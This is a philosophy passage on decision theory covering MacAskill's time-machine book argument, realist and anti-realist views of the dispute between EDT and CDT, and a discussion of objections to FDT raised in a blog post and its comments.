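MacAskill and colleagues give another argument that there must be some sense in which an agent ought to allow for her uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. Suppose that before she chooses between taking one box and taking both, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that explains the correct decision theory so clearly that every reader will agree with it. Reading it costs $5. According to EDT, it is better to take one box straight away than to pay $5 first, and according to CDT, the same is true of taking both. Buying the book is therefore not the best option under either theory, yet it seems reckless not to buy it when lives are at stake. However, she has a reason to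 buy it only if there is a correct theory for it to explain.

### What if there is no correct theory?

Perhaps the book would record only that V is higher for taking one box and U is higher for taking both. If EDT and CDT only stipulate what an agent is to maximise, there may be nothing else to discover.

On one version of this view, the dispute is verbal, because the one-boxer uses "rational" for choices that maximise V and the two-boxer for choices that maximise U. But they would still choose differently if nobody used the word, as in the bomb case.

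Another version says that evidentialists and causalists differ in attitude, because evidentialists care about what their choices indicate and causalists care about what their choices bring about. Neither has misdescribed anything, and we shouldn't expect argument to bring them to agree. However, differences in what people care about normally appear in their utilities, and here both want only money. The anti-realist therefore has to say that people can differ fundamentally about how to pursue money as well as about how much they want it. That position is coherent, and some philosophers already take a similar one about risk, on which neither Buchak's cautious agent nor an ordinary expected utility maximiser need be making a mistake.

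A realist will reply that no stipulated definition answers the agent's question. Standing in front of the boxes, she knows that one option maximises V and the other maximises U, but she can still ask "What should I do?", and she isn't asking how to use a word. If somebody defines a third quantity, she will learn which option maximises that as well, but she still won't know what she should do. Realists conclude that EDT and CDT are competing answers to her question.

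An anti-realist can accept that the question stays open but deny that it has an answer to discover. Someone who knows all the facts about tea and coffee can still ask which to have, and she settles the question by choosing. The realist will say that this comparison leaves out the agent's worry that she might be getting it wrong, which would make her want the book. The anti-realist can describe that worry as ambivalence between two attitudes. The agent might still pay for the book, but only as she might pay to talk to a persuasive friend.

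The realist's argument shows that we can't end the debate by calling each definition a stipulation, because an agent still has to decide which stipulation to act on, but it doesn't show that one of them is correct. Even if one is, we can't tell which from that fact alone, so a realist still has to compare reasons, as DiGiovanni recommends. An anti-realist doesn't have to treat all theories alike either. A theory on which people should choose as Wells's Dudley does would still fail by every comparison. There could be a fact about which theories are bad even if there is no fact about which of the others is best.

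### Two sides talking past each other

Schmied's recent example of an argument that never reached the real disagreement is the discussion under a post attacking FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Hardly anybody mentioned metaphysics, and much of the discussion was about what "rational" and "decision theory" should mean. Like MacAskill, the blogger separates rational acts from useful dispositions. He argues that someone who has found the bomb knows that taking the left-hand box will bring her no benefit, so taking it is irrational. One commenter complained that the blogger was winning the argument by definition. Another replied that the phrase "no benefit" assumes CDT, and that the same reasoning would lead people to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

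Critics of FDT use probabilities based on what the agent now knows, while its defenders use the probabilities from before the prediction. Each side's calculation is correct given its own probabilities, so neither can persuade the other by repeating it.

Another objection in the post doesn't depend on what "rational" means. FDT has to determine which other computations would have different results if the agent's own algorithm had a different output. MacAskill asks whether a foreign calculator runs the same algorithm as ours if it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. A commenter said it does, because knowing what one calculator shows helps us work out what the other will show.

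But a gene that makes people likely to take both boxes could pass that test too, since knowing an agent's choice helps us work out whether she has the gene. The post argues that under that test, FDT becomes an updateless form of EDT, which abstains in the smoking lesion. Another comment offered a stricter test that relies on proof instead of correlation. Suppose twins run the same program in two programming languages that differ only in which letters are capitals. We can prove that translating between them never changes what a program does, so if one twin cooperates, the other must too.

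That works for twins whose programs differ by a known translation. No such proof exists for a twin who is merely similar, so FDT still doesn't specify what the agent is supposed to maximise in that case.
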